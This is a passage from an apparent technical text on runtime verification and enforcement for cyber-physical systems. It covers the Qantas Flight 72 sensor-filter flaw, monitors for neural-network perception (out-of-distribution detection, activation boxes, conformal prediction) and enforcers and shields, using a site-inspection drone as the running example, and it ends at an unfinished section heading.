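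The alternation number of a property is the length of the longest sequence in which each step adds observations and changes the state from legal to illegal or back. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that for every *k* up to the number of monitors, there is a property with alternation number *k* that requires at least *k* different opinions. They also give a method that needs at most *k* + 1. Some properties therefore need more than three verdicts (true, false and inconclusive), or even four (true, false, presumably true and presumably false).

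*Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2025) criticises an important simplification in this line of work, the assumption that the monitored system does not change while the monitors reach their verdicts. *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, extends the result to LTL formulas. It shows that 2⌈*k*/2⌉ + 4 verdict values are enough for a formula with alternation number *k*, where ⌈*k*/2⌉ is *k*/2 rounded up, so a formula with alternation number 4 needs at most eight.

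### Qantas Flight 72

Sequence numbers and beacons can reveal a missing message, but not one with wrong content. On 7 October 2008, the flight control computers of an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pushed the nose down twice within three minutes. They had reacted to false readings that one of three measuring units had sent as valid data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that the accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members, twelve people seriously.

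The readings concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wings lose lift, and the computers lower the nose to prevent this. Each of the three units supplied its own value. The computers checked and used them as follows:

1. They compared the three values every 40 milliseconds. If one differed from the middle value by more than a set threshold for over a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
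2. They normally used the average of values 1 and 2 to control the aircraft, and limited how fast this average could change.
3. If value 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, they ignored both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the new average of values 1 and 2 once, without limiting its change and without repeating the comparison in step 3.

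This worked for almost every kind of error. The computers ignored a single short spike, and they rejected a unit whose value stayed wrong for more than a second before the 1.2 seconds ended. It failed only when one unit produced two short spikes and the second was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit. The first started the waiting period, and the second was present when the computers accepted the next average unchecked.

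Airbus reproduced the first drop in a simulation with a false value of 50.6° and a correct one of 2.3°. The computers treated the average, about 26°, as dangerously high and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10° to lower the nose. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

The other two units worked normally throughout, so the middle of the three values would have stayed close to the true angle. The computers used the middle value for most other measurements, but Airbus did not use it for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left. In a test flight in December 1991, an earlier version of the software had rejected unit 1 for this reason. Airbus then added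 the 1.2-second waiting period, which introduced the flaw.

The engineers' safety assessment had considered that a false angle might push the nose down, but the only cause it identified was two units failing at once, with a calculated probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure, and Airbus had never seen them. The ATSB thinks that systematically examining how all types of input affect the algorithm, especially when it switches modes, would probably have revealed the flaw. For a small filter, this can take little work. If the drone's altimeter had a similar filter and took a reading every 40 milliseconds, an engineer could try two short spikes at every spacing up to two seconds in 50 simulated runs.

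The A330 and the related A340 had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known case in which the pattern had pushed the nose down. The same unit had produced spikes on a flight in 2006 with no reported effect on the flight path, and the computers filtered out nearly all of the spikes on Flight 72 as well. A long record of flights without an accident had therefore not revealed the flaw.

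Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed the associated fault message. It then removed the waiting period from the software and added a check that rejects a unit whose angle-of-attack values oscillate. Qantas's A330s had the new software by November 2009. A review of the other measurements found some weaknesses in handling repeated spikes, but only when one of the three units had already failed. The investigators concluded that the faulty unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but they never found what triggered this.

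## Monitoring learned components

On Flight 72, one unit gave false readings of an angle while two others measured it correctly. Other information has no such physical instrument to measure it. Suppose the operator fits the drone with a camera and a neural network that recognises people, and adds a rule that the drone must stay more than 10 m from everyone. An engineer can write this as G(*p* − 10 > 0), where *p* is the distance to the nearest person in metres, and a program can check it easily. But *p* depends on the network. If the network fails to detect a painter on a roof, the monitor uses the distance to somebody else and reports no violation.

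### Why there is no formula to check

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values. Engineers give it labelled examples, such as photographs with and without people, and an algorithm changes the values until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

To check these answers directly, a monitor would need a formula for "this image shows a person" that is true of someone kneeling behind a pipe in a hooded jacket and false of a poster of a person. Nobody can write such a formula, which is why designers use a neural network. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements refer to objects and their positions, while a camera supplies only pixels.

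The correct answer is also unavailable during the flight. In a test, people label the images and count the network's mistakes. If a program on the drone could label images as reliably as people do, the drone could use that program instead of the network. Predictions of motion are easier to check, because a monitor can compare a person's predicted position with the position measured two seconds later. But by then the drone may have acted on the prediction, and the measured position may also come from a network that makes mistakes.

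Engineers therefore measure something else that tends to go along with errors:

| Method | What it measures | What it stands for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | how unlike the training examples an image is | whether the network's answer is unreliable | the network misreads a familiar scene |
| Activation monitor | whether values inside the network are in their usual range | whether the network is handling a familiar kind of image | a new kind of object produces usual values |
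| Consistency check | whether sensors or successive images agree | whether the answer is correct | every source makes the same mistake |
| Learned operational design domain | whether conditions match those in which the network did well | whether the network works here and now | the cause of the error is not among the measured conditions |
| Conformal prediction | how large the errors were in earlier runs | how large the next error may be | the new run differs from the earlier ones |

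### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A network trained to distinguish people, pipes and ladders must label an image of a dog as one of the three. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution, because it does not come from the same source as the training examples. A detector should recognise it and replace the network's answer with "unknown".

The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence. Many networks end with a calculation called softmax, which turns the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.97 for "person", 0.02 for "pipe" and 0.01 for "ladder". The detector rejects the answer if the largest number is below a threshold. Although these numbers look like probabilities, ordinary training does not teach a network to lower the largest one for unfamiliar images.

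*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) illustrates the problem with a network that had learned three kinds of clothing. The network tended to assign images of a fourth kind to one of those three with high confidence, just as it did with familiar images. A detector therefore needs a very high confidence threshold to reject them. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 still worked poorly when the network had learned only a few classes.

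### Activation monitors

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling instead check values inside the network. A network consists of layers of small units called neurons, and an activation is the number that a neuron outputs for a particular image. The researchers assume that images of the same class produce similar activations in the layers near the output. They build a monitor for one layer as follows:

1. Run the network on the training images and record the activations for every image it classifies correctly.
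2. Within each class, group similar sets of activations.
3. For each group, store the smallest and largest value of every neuron. Geometrically, these limits form a box.
4. During operation, accept the network's answer if the activations lie inside one of the boxes for the class it has chosen. Otherwise, report "do not know".

In an example with two neurons, the training inputs of one class give values from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The monitor accepts an input with the values 0.02 and 0.35 and rejects one with 0.30 and 0.35. Because a box stores limits for each neuron separately, the monitor also accepts 0.04 and 0.39, although no training input produced these two values together.

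A monitor of this kind never rejects an input from its own training data. The boxes have converged when no further input from a known class would enlarge them. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that, once this happens, any image the monitor rejects does not belong to the class the network has chosen. An engineer cannot establish convergence from a finite number of images, because the next image from a known class, such as a person in unfamiliar clothing, may enlarge the boxes.

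An activation inside the box does not mean that the network's answer is right, because unfamiliar objects may also produce activations there. The network might classify a crouching worker as a pipe, for example, and produce activations typical of pipes.

The researchers tested the method on four collections of small images, including handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They trained each network on some of the classes and tested it on all of them, so the remaining classes served as unfamiliar inputs. To imitate convergence, they also built boxes from the test images of the known classes. This removed the false warnings and often hardly changed the number of unfamiliar images the monitor caught. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, and their boxes did not converge well enough, so the researchers enlarged them by 10%.

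The checks took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. An older method, which stores patterns of active and inactive neurons, ran out of memory on a layer with 84 neurons. Shapes that also limit pairs of neurons are more precise than boxes, but on the handwritten digits they took 121 seconds, while boxes in four layers took two seconds, caught more unfamiliar images and raised fewer false warnings. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes, after a preliminary comparison with other shapes.

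These experiments support the method for small classifiers when the unfamiliar inputs belong to classes entirely missing from the training data. They are weaker evidence that it would work on images from a drone's camera, which may be unfamiliar because of rain on the lens or a familiar person in an unfamiliar position.

### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that more training data is not always enough to produce a better detector. In their model, the detector learns only from familiar examples, and nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will occur or how often. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest error that any detector of the chosen type could achieve. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and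 unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

If all combinations are possible, detection is not learnable for any type of detector that can give more than one answer. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose a blurred outline at dusk appears in 1% of the familiar images, where it is a worker, and in 50% of the unfamiliar ones, where it is some animal. The best decision depends on how common unfamiliar images are:

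| Unfamiliar images among 10,000 | Outlines that are familiar | Outlines that are unfamiliar | Decision with fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 50 | accept |
| 1,000 | 90 | 500 | reject |

The training data contain only familiar images, so they look the same in both cases. An algorithm therefore has no basis for choosing between the two decisions, even with more familiar images.

Detection can fail even if no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. Suppose the training images include workers in yellow and in orange jackets. An image of someone in a colour between the two may show an ordinary worker whom the training data happened to leave out, or it may belong to an unfamiliar group. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem for such cases, which applies if the detectors have limited complexity, they can accept infinitely many inputs, and every input can be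 rejected by at least one of them. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks (in which every neuron receives the outputs of the whole previous layer), detection when the two categories don't overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, so the theorem does not strictly rule out a detector for the drone. In practice this helps little, because even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible versions. Fang and colleagues also show that, when there is a single familiar class, the detectors under consideration must include almost every possible way of dividing the inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

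Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that OOD detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap and the algorithm may choose any detector. This result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues and shows that limited complexity is not the real obstacle. After any finite number of examples, infinitely many explanations still fit the data.

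Detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the number of examples grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, an engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

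Someone has to know how far apart the two groups are and how to measure that distance in a way that separates them. Comparing pixels works poorly, because a worker who moves slightly to the left changes thousands of them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the groups may be further apart in the internal values of a suitably trained network. This would help explain why activation monitors can work, but it does not show that the gap exists for a particular drone.

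The theorems affect how an engineer should read benchmark results. Fang and colleagues distinguish between unfamiliar inputs that are far from the training data and those that are near it. Photographs of textures are far from handwritten digits, and detection is learnable under suitable conditions. Two collections of similar photographs are near each other and may overlap, in which case detection may be impossible to learn. A detector that responds to snow on the site may therefore still miss a child in a carnival costume. Garov and Chaudhuri think that existing methods may do well on benchmarks because the test data have favourable properties. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024), a longer version of the theory, proves impossibility theorems for the performance measures commonly used in such benchmarks.

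### Consistency checks

A monitor can compare a network's answers with each other even if it cannot tell which are correct. If the network recognises a person in ten successive images, finds nobody in the next and recognises the person again a tenth of a second later, at least one answer is probably wrong. Henzinger and colleagues mention a temporal logic by Dokhanchi and others for writing consistency rules about video. For the drone, an engineer could write "a person who is not near the edge of the image stays recognised for the next half second" and monitor it like any other property with a deadline.

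This formula checks only the network's answers, so it finds no contradiction when the network consistently misses a painter or mistakes a statue for a person. A contradiction can also have a harmless cause, such as a worker stepping behind a tank.

Comparing two kinds of sensor catches some steady errors. A thermal camera might register the painter's body heat while the ordinary camera's network finds nobody. The benefit depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. If each misses 1% of people and the misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. If half of each sensor's misses come from fog that blinds both, they miss the same person in at least 0.5% of cases, 50 times as often. Separate tests would show a 1% miss rate for each sensor in either case, so engineers have to test the two together in the same bad weather.

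### Learning the operational design domain

An engineer may not need to judge each image if the flight conditions already show that the network is unreliable. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the network is meant to work. An operator might specify daylight, no fog and a height below 60 m. These conditions are easy to check, but they may not match those in which the network actually works.

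An engineer can find the limits by testing in a simulator, which places people on a virtual site so that the engineer knows where they are. The engineer varies the light, weather and height, records when the network makes serious errors, and trains a second, simpler program to predict these errors from quantities the drone can measure. Suppose the network finds 99% of people when the sun is high but only 70% when the drone is above 40 m and the sun is low. The second program can then learn to warn about this combination, even though each condition alone is acceptable.

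Torfah, Xie and others worked on learning such domains in a 2022 paper, *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*. *ScenicProver* (2025), which presents a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, cites both this paper and one by Torfah and Seshia on monitors for black-box models. Monitoring a black box requires only its inputs and outputs, whereas an activation monitor requires access to the network's layers. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) cites later work on ensembles of monitors and on active learning, in which the algorithm selects the next cases to try.

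The learned limits reflect the network's reliability only as far as the tests represent the real site. If the simulator has no wet roofs, the second program cannot learn that reflections cause errors. It also cannot use a condition that the drone does not measure, such as dirt on the lens. Within the learned limits, the network still misses 1% of people in good light, and the monitor does not warn of these misses.

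Zheng and colleagues want a network to pass these limits on to other programs. Along with "person, 14 m away", it should give its uncertainty and the conditions under which the answer is expected to be reliable, and it should report "unknown" when those conditions do not hold. The monitor for the 10 m rule could then give an inconclusive verdict instead of treating the absence of a recognised person as evidence that nobody is there.

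### Conformal prediction

None of these methods estimates how often the monitor will be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a safety margin, does so for systems whose future a program can predict, if an engineer can measure the errors in its earlier predictions. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to robustness, the number that indicates by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula.

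Suppose the drone should predict, one minute after take-off, whether it will stay below 120 m for the next ten seconds. The formula needs a time limit like this one, because the engineer must be able to find out afterwards whether the prediction was right. With an error level of 5%, the method has five steps:

1. Train a program to predict the drone's height. The method works with any predictor, including a neural network.
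2. Collect 99 further runs that played no part in the training. These are the calibration runs.
3. For each one, calculate the predicted robustness at the one-minute mark and the true robustness from the ten seconds that followed. The error is the predicted value minus the true one, so a positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest as the margin. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, rounded up if necessary.
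5. In a new run, report "safe" if the predicted robustness is greater than the margin.

Suppose the 95th smallest error is 4 m. If the predicted peak is 113 m, the predicted robustness is 7 m, which is more than 4 m, so the monitor reports "safe". If the predicted peak is 117 m, the predicted robustness is 3 m, which is less than 4 m, so the monitor does not report "safe", although the drone may well stay below the limit.

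The position in step 4 gives a 5% probability that the new run's error exceeds the margin, if the new run comes from the same conditions as the others and no two errors are equal. Including the new run, there are 100 errors, and under these assumptions the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest. This argument requires no knowledge of the drone's physics and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

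The guarantee holds even with a poor predictor, but the margin is then large, so the monitor rarely reports "safe". Better predictions therefore make the method more useful. In slides on *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, Sankaranarayanan compares extrapolating a vehicle's movement with first inferring where it is heading. Inferring the goal gave more accurate predictions over longer periods, but it required a simplified model of the vehicle's motion and a restricted set of possible goals.

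### What the 5% refers to

The monitor calls a run safe when the run actually violates the rule only if the predicted robustness is above the margin and the true robustness is zero or less, which means the prediction error is larger than the margin. If new runs resemble the calibration runs, errors this large occur in at most 5% of runs, so at most 5% of all runs both violate the rule and are called safe.

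A run called safe can have more than a 5% chance of violating the rule, because the 5% limit is a share of all runs, not just those called safe. If the monitor calls 200 out of 1,000 runs safe, the guarantee allows 50 of those 200, or a quarter, to violate the rule. If the monitor calls only 50 runs safe, the guarantee allows all of them to violate the rule.

Errors can concentrate in this way because the monitor selects runs with high predicted robustness. Some predictions are high because the drone is far below the limit, and others because the predictor greatly overestimated the robustness. In strong gusts, nearly all the high predictions might be overestimates.

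Lindemann and colleagues word their theorem more loosely. They state that the probability of satisfying the formula is at least 95% if the predicted robustness exceeds the margin, which a reader could easily take to mean that at least 95% of the runs called safe satisfy the formula. Their proof instead bounds the error over all runs, and they note that their probabilities are unconditional.

An operator who wants at most 5% violations among the runs called safe can choose a stricter error level. If the monitor calls 20% of runs safe, a level of 1% is enough, because 1% of all runs is 5% of those called safe. At that level, with 99 calibration runs, the margin equals the largest calibration error. The larger margin reduces the share of runs called safe, so the engineer has to measure that share again. A level of 5% requires at least 19 calibration runs, and a level of 0.1% at least 999. With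 fewer, the margin is infinite and the monitor never reports "safe".

The guarantee has two further limits. First, the 5% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have collected, so the rate for any one set may be higher. With 99 runs, the true share of errors above the margin typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. Second, the guarantee covers a prediction at one fixed moment. If the drone makes ten predictions during a flight, each at the 5% level, up to half of all flights could include at least one wrong "safe" prediction.

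Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulators. For an F-16 fighter aircraft, they used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, and predicted whether the aircraft would stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. The prediction error was within the margin in 96 of the 100 test runs, and no run predicted to be safe violated the altitude requirement. For a simulated car on a long left turn, they calibrated with 200 runs for each of two steering programs. The error was within the margin in 95 of 100 test runs for each program. In one of the 200 test runs, the car was predicted to be safe but left the permitted part of the lane.

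These results agree with the theory, but the test runs came from the same simulators as the calibration runs. The counts also cover all test runs, so they do not show what share of the runs that were called safe violated the rule.

The same researchers describe an indirect version that calculates a margin for every future time step and then assumes the worst case within those margins. It can show which part of a formula is at risk and when. It also needs far more data, because the allowed 5% chance of error has to be divided among the steps. With 200 steps, each gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs instead of 19. Lindemann and colleagues had too few runs to use it for the car.

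### When conditions change

If an engineer calibrates the monitor in summer and uses it in winter, or calibrates it in a simulator and uses it on a real drone, the new error is not equally likely to take each of the 100 positions, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) restores a guarantee by assuming that the engineer knows an upper limit on how much the new conditions differ from the old ones.

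One measure of this difference is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. If the distance is at most 2%, an error that exceeds the margin in 3% of runs under the old conditions does so in at most 5% under the new ones. The engineer therefore calibrates for 3% to obtain a guarantee of 5%. With the drone's 99 calibration runs, this changes the margin as follows:

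| Largest assumed change | Margin |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95th smallest error |
| 2% | 97th smallest error |
| 4% | largest error |
| 5% or more | infinite |

In the last row, more calibration runs do not help. The change alone could cause all the errors that the guarantee permits, so no finite margin is large enough.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simple F-16 example in which the random variation in the recorded height was larger in use than during calibration. They chose an error level of 20% and assumed a change of 14.2%. In 50 repetitions with 100 test runs each, the version that predicts robustness directly reached the guaranteed 80% with the adjustment but not without it. Indirect versions reached 80% even without the adjustment because their margins were already conservative.

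The guarantee depends on the actual change staying within the assumed limit. In a second study, on a simulated robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated the change by comparing 800 runs from the old conditions with 800 from the new ones. An operator who has already flown 800 times in winter could recalibrate with those flights instead, but an operator who has not yet flown in winter has to guess the limit.

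A small physical change can be large by this measure. In the robot-arm study, a box started at a random point in a square 20 cm wide, and the new conditions shifted the square by 1 cm along each axis. The two squares overlap by about 90%, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of starting positions is almost 10%. An engineer who used this figure with an error level of 5% would get an infinite margin. Zhao and colleagues instead measured the change in the prediction errors, which may be much smaller if the predictor works equally well from both squares. Finding out whether it is smaller requires runs from the new conditions.

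## Which violations a monitor can prevent

A monitor's prediction that the drone will cross the fence in two seconds helps only if someone or something can still change the drone's course. A monitor that intervenes is called an enforcer. On the drone, it would sit between the control program and the motors, read each command before the drone carries it out, and block or change it if necessary. In practice, the boundary between enforcers and monitors that only look for errors is blurred. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier point out in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (2011) that a monitor that only looks for errors may start an error-handling routine when it finds one.

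Researchers usually make two demands on an enforcer. Soundness means that its output always satisfies the property. (The soundness of a monitor's verdicts is a different concept.) Transparency means that the enforcer doesn't change behaviour that already satisfies the property. An enforcer that never lets the drone take off is sound for P1, P2 and P5, but it isn't transparent. If it passed on every command instead, it would be transparent but no longer sound. A property is enforceable if some enforcer meets both demands, which depends on what the enforcer can do.

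### Halting the system

The simplest enforcer watches a single run and halts the program just before a step that would break the rule. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems work this way. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), argued that such a mechanism can enforce nothing beyond safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The mechanism observes only one run, so each run must satisfy or violate the rule by itself. This excludes rules that compare several runs, such as the secrecy of the confidential hall.
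2. The mechanism does not know what comes next. If the trace so far is unacceptable, it has to halt the program at once, even if a later step could put things right, because the run might end before that step. An acceptable trace therefore cannot have an unacceptable beginning.
3. If the mechanism rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps, so every violation must show in a finite prefix.

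Together, these conditions describe safety properties. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a shop. A mechanism can prevent the shop's program from doing anything else before delivering, but cannot guarantee delivery, because the program may stop first. Likewise, halting the drone's program cannot make it serve an inspection request.

Halting earlier than necessary never violates a safety property. An engineer can therefore run several monitors that halt the system side by side to enforce several rules, or enforce a stricter rule than the one required. However, a stricter rule also blocks acceptable behaviour.

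Schneider's mechanism must observe every relevant step, and the program must be unable to tamper with the mechanism. To enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a file, an engineer has to find every way the program can send a message. To enforce P5, the engineer would have to find every route by which a take-off command can reach the motors, including the remote control and any function that resumes an interrupted flight.

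Halting is also a poor remedy when the machine is in the air. If the enforcer switched off the motors whenever the drone approached the fence, the drone might satisfy P1 but fall on someone inside the fence.

### Holding back and adding actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more powerful enforcer, the edit automaton, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). It can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions the program has not requested. It can therefore hold back a series of actions, let the program continue as if they had succeeded, and carry them out once the whole series is acceptable. Databases use the same idea for transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all.

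Suppose the site's owner requires an entry in the access log after every upload of photographs, and one entry may cover several uploads. This is not a safety property, because a later entry can always make up for a missing one. A mechanism that can only halt the program would have to stop it at the first upload, even if the program was about to write the entry. An edit automaton can wait:

| The program attempts | The enforcer carries out |
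|---|---|
| upload A | nothing yet |
| upload B | nothing yet |
| log entry | upload A, upload B, log entry |
| upload C | nothing yet |

If the program crashes after the last step, upload C never happens and the rule still holds. The enforcer is also transparent, because it eventually carries out every acceptable series in its original order.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any renewal property if a program can decide whether a finite trace is acceptable and if doing nothing is acceptable. In a renewal property, an infinite trace is acceptable exactly if infinitely many of its finite prefixes are acceptable, so the enforcer can hold actions back until they complete an acceptable prefix and then release them. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

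The log rule is no longer a renewal property if each upload needs its own entry. Suppose the program attempts upload 1, upload 2, entry 1, upload 3, entry 2, and so on forever. Every upload eventually gets its entry, but at least one entry is still missing at every point after the first upload. The enforcer would therefore never release any of these actions, although the complete run is acceptable.

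P4 shows how much this theory assumes. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, note that renewal properties coincide with response properties, which include G(*request* → F *served*). In theory, an edit automaton can therefore enforce P4, even though no monitor can reach a verdict on it. The enforcer would hold back the event *request* until the drone had served it. The trace would never contain an unserved request, but the person who had asked for the inspection might wait forever.

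The proof assumes that the enforcer can hold back any action without affecting what the program does next. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails. An enforcer cannot hold back an email while the program waits for the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. It also cannot hold back an action whose effect depends on when it happens, or insert one that requires a secret key it does not have. Likewise, the drone's program cannot continue as if the drone had flown to a roof, because it needs the photographs taken there.

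### Events that an enforcer can see but not stop

Schneider noticed that some safety properties are unenforceable. If a rule says that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, halting the program does not help, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting works.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this observation into the theory. They divide events into controllable ones, which the enforcer can prevent by halting the system, and ones that are only observable, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

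- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request.

An enforcer can observe a failure, count the ticks and refuse any login that comes too early. It cannot enforce the delivery rule by refusing anything, because the event that violates that rule is a tick, which it cannot refuse. After a request and three ticks, the trace is still acceptable, and it violates the rule only if the fourth tick comes before the delivery.

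Basin and colleagues prove that a property is enforceable in this setting if and only if it meets three conditions. The event that makes a violation inevitable must always be controllable. A program must be able to decide whether a finite trace can still be extended to an acceptable one. The empty trace must be acceptable. For rules in LTL, or in a metric temporal logic that counts time in whole units, an algorithm can check all three conditions before the system runs. The check is PSPACE-complete for LTL and EXPSPACE-complete for the metric logic, so it can take a lot of time and memory for long formulas.

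Some events don't fit into two groups, because an enforcer may be able to add an event but not block it. Khoury and Hallé therefore distinguish four kinds, which the drone can illustrate:

| Kind of event | Can the enforcer block it? | Can the enforcer add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| controllable | yes | yes | a command to change speed |
| suppressible | yes | no | a take-off command, if only staff may launch the drone |
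| insertable | no | yes | an emergency landing command, if nobody may block the pilot's own |
| observable | no | no | a clock tick, a gust, a battery warning |

Basin and colleagues call an event "controllable" if the enforcer can block it. The commands in the table are distinct from their effects. For example, an enforcer can add a landing command, but it can only observe whether the drone touches down.

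### The drone's five properties

What an enforcer can do for each property depends on the event that completes the violation:

| Property | What completes a violation | What an enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|
| P1: stays inside the fence | movement, which speed and wind can prolong | refuse or change commands early enough |
| P2: stays below 120 m | movement, as for P1 | the same |
| P3: lands within 60 s of a warning | the clock | order a landing early enough |
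| P4: eventually serves every request | no single event | nothing by refusing commands |
| P5: no take-off before a passed self-test | the take-off | refuse the take-off command |

P5 is the easy case. The enforcer blocks the take-off command until the self-test has passed, and the drone stays safely on its pad.

An enforcer cannot guarantee P3 just by refusing commands, because the violation occurs when 60 seconds pass without a landing. Ordering a landing as soon as the warning arrives works only if the drone can still land within that time. The engineer could ensure this with a stricter rule that the drone must always stay within 60 seconds of a landing place. For example, a drone at a height of 90 m that descends at 3 m/s needs 30 seconds to descend, which leaves 30 seconds to reach a point above the landing place. At 10 m/s, it can therefore be up to 300 m away. An enforcer can refuse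 commands that would take the drone beyond this distance. But it would also refuse them on flights without a battery warning, which satisfy P3 wherever the drone goes, so it is not transparent for P3. The guarantee also depends on working motors, a free landing place and a limit on headwinds.

For P1, the enforcer has to act before the drone reaches the fence, because a moving drone cannot stop instantly. How much earlier depends on the drone's speed and on the strongest wind it has to withstand.

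### Shields as games solved in advance

An engineer can calculate the latest safe moment by treating the flight as a game between the drone and the wind. In a simplified version, the drone flies straight towards the fence over squares of equal size. Its speed ranges from two squares per step forwards to one square per step backwards, and each command can change it by at most one. After each command, the wind may or may not push the drone one further square towards the fence. An algorithm works backwards from the violation:

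1. Mark every situation outside the fence as lost.
2. Mark every situation in which each available command could lead to a lost situation.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new situation gets a mark.

The unmarked situations form the winning region, from which the drone can always stay inside the fence, whatever the wind does. In this game, the drone needs the following number of free squares in front of it:

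| Current speed towards the fence | Free squares needed in calm air | Free squares needed with wind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the drone has four free squares and a speed of 1, and its program orders a speed of 2. A gust would leave the drone with one free square at speed 2. It needs three at that speed, so the enforcer blocks the command. Keeping the speed at 1 would leave at least two free squares, which is enough. An enforcer built for calm air would allow one free square at speed 2, and a gust in the next step would carry the drone across the fence.

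*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses such games to generate enforcers, called shields, for digital circuits. A shield receives the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only if necessary. It must produce an output at every step without delay, so it cannot halt the circuit or hold back an action until the situation becomes clearer. In this version of the game, the environment chooses an input and the system then responds with an output. The shield may intervene as soon as the circuit's output would leave the winning region, because it could be too late if the shield waited for the actual violation.

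Their main example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass from one road to the other without a step in which both have red. The full controller may be too complicated to verify, since it may also have to handle traffic sensors, pedestrian buttons and other crossings, but the shield needs only these three rules.

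Suppose the farm road has green and the controller wrongly gives green to both roads. The shield can keep the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot determine which the controller should have chosen. It therefore tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out, which avoids unnecessary corrections. If the controller next gives green to the highway alone, the shield treats red for both roads as the correct earlier output and accepts the change.

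Bloem and colleagues also limit how long a correction may last. After an error, the shield may deviate from the circuit's output for at most *k* steps in a row. If the circuit makes another error during those steps, the shield switches to a mode that still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its corrections small. The algorithm starts with *k* = 1 and increases *k* until a shield exists or *k* reaches a limit set by the user.

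For the traffic light, their program found a shield with *k* = 1 in a fraction of a second. After simplification, the shield needed only five memory elements and 41 logic gates. Another example was a circuit that controls access to a shared data connection. In a recorded run, the circuit set a signal at the wrong step, and the shield corrected that value and left the others unchanged.

The time to generate a shield can grow exponentially with the number of states in the rules' state machine, but it does not depend on the size of the circuit. An engineer can therefore build a shield for a circuit that is too large to verify if the critical rules are few and simple. *Shield Synthesis* leaves open which deviations do the least harm. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) presents a method that lets the engineer set strict limits on deviations and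 then minimises the total number of changed outputs within those limits.

These results come from circuits, where a shield can set the outputs exactly. A shield on the drone can set only the commands, so its guarantee depends on how accurately the game describes the drone's movement and the wind.

### Enforcement between clock ticks

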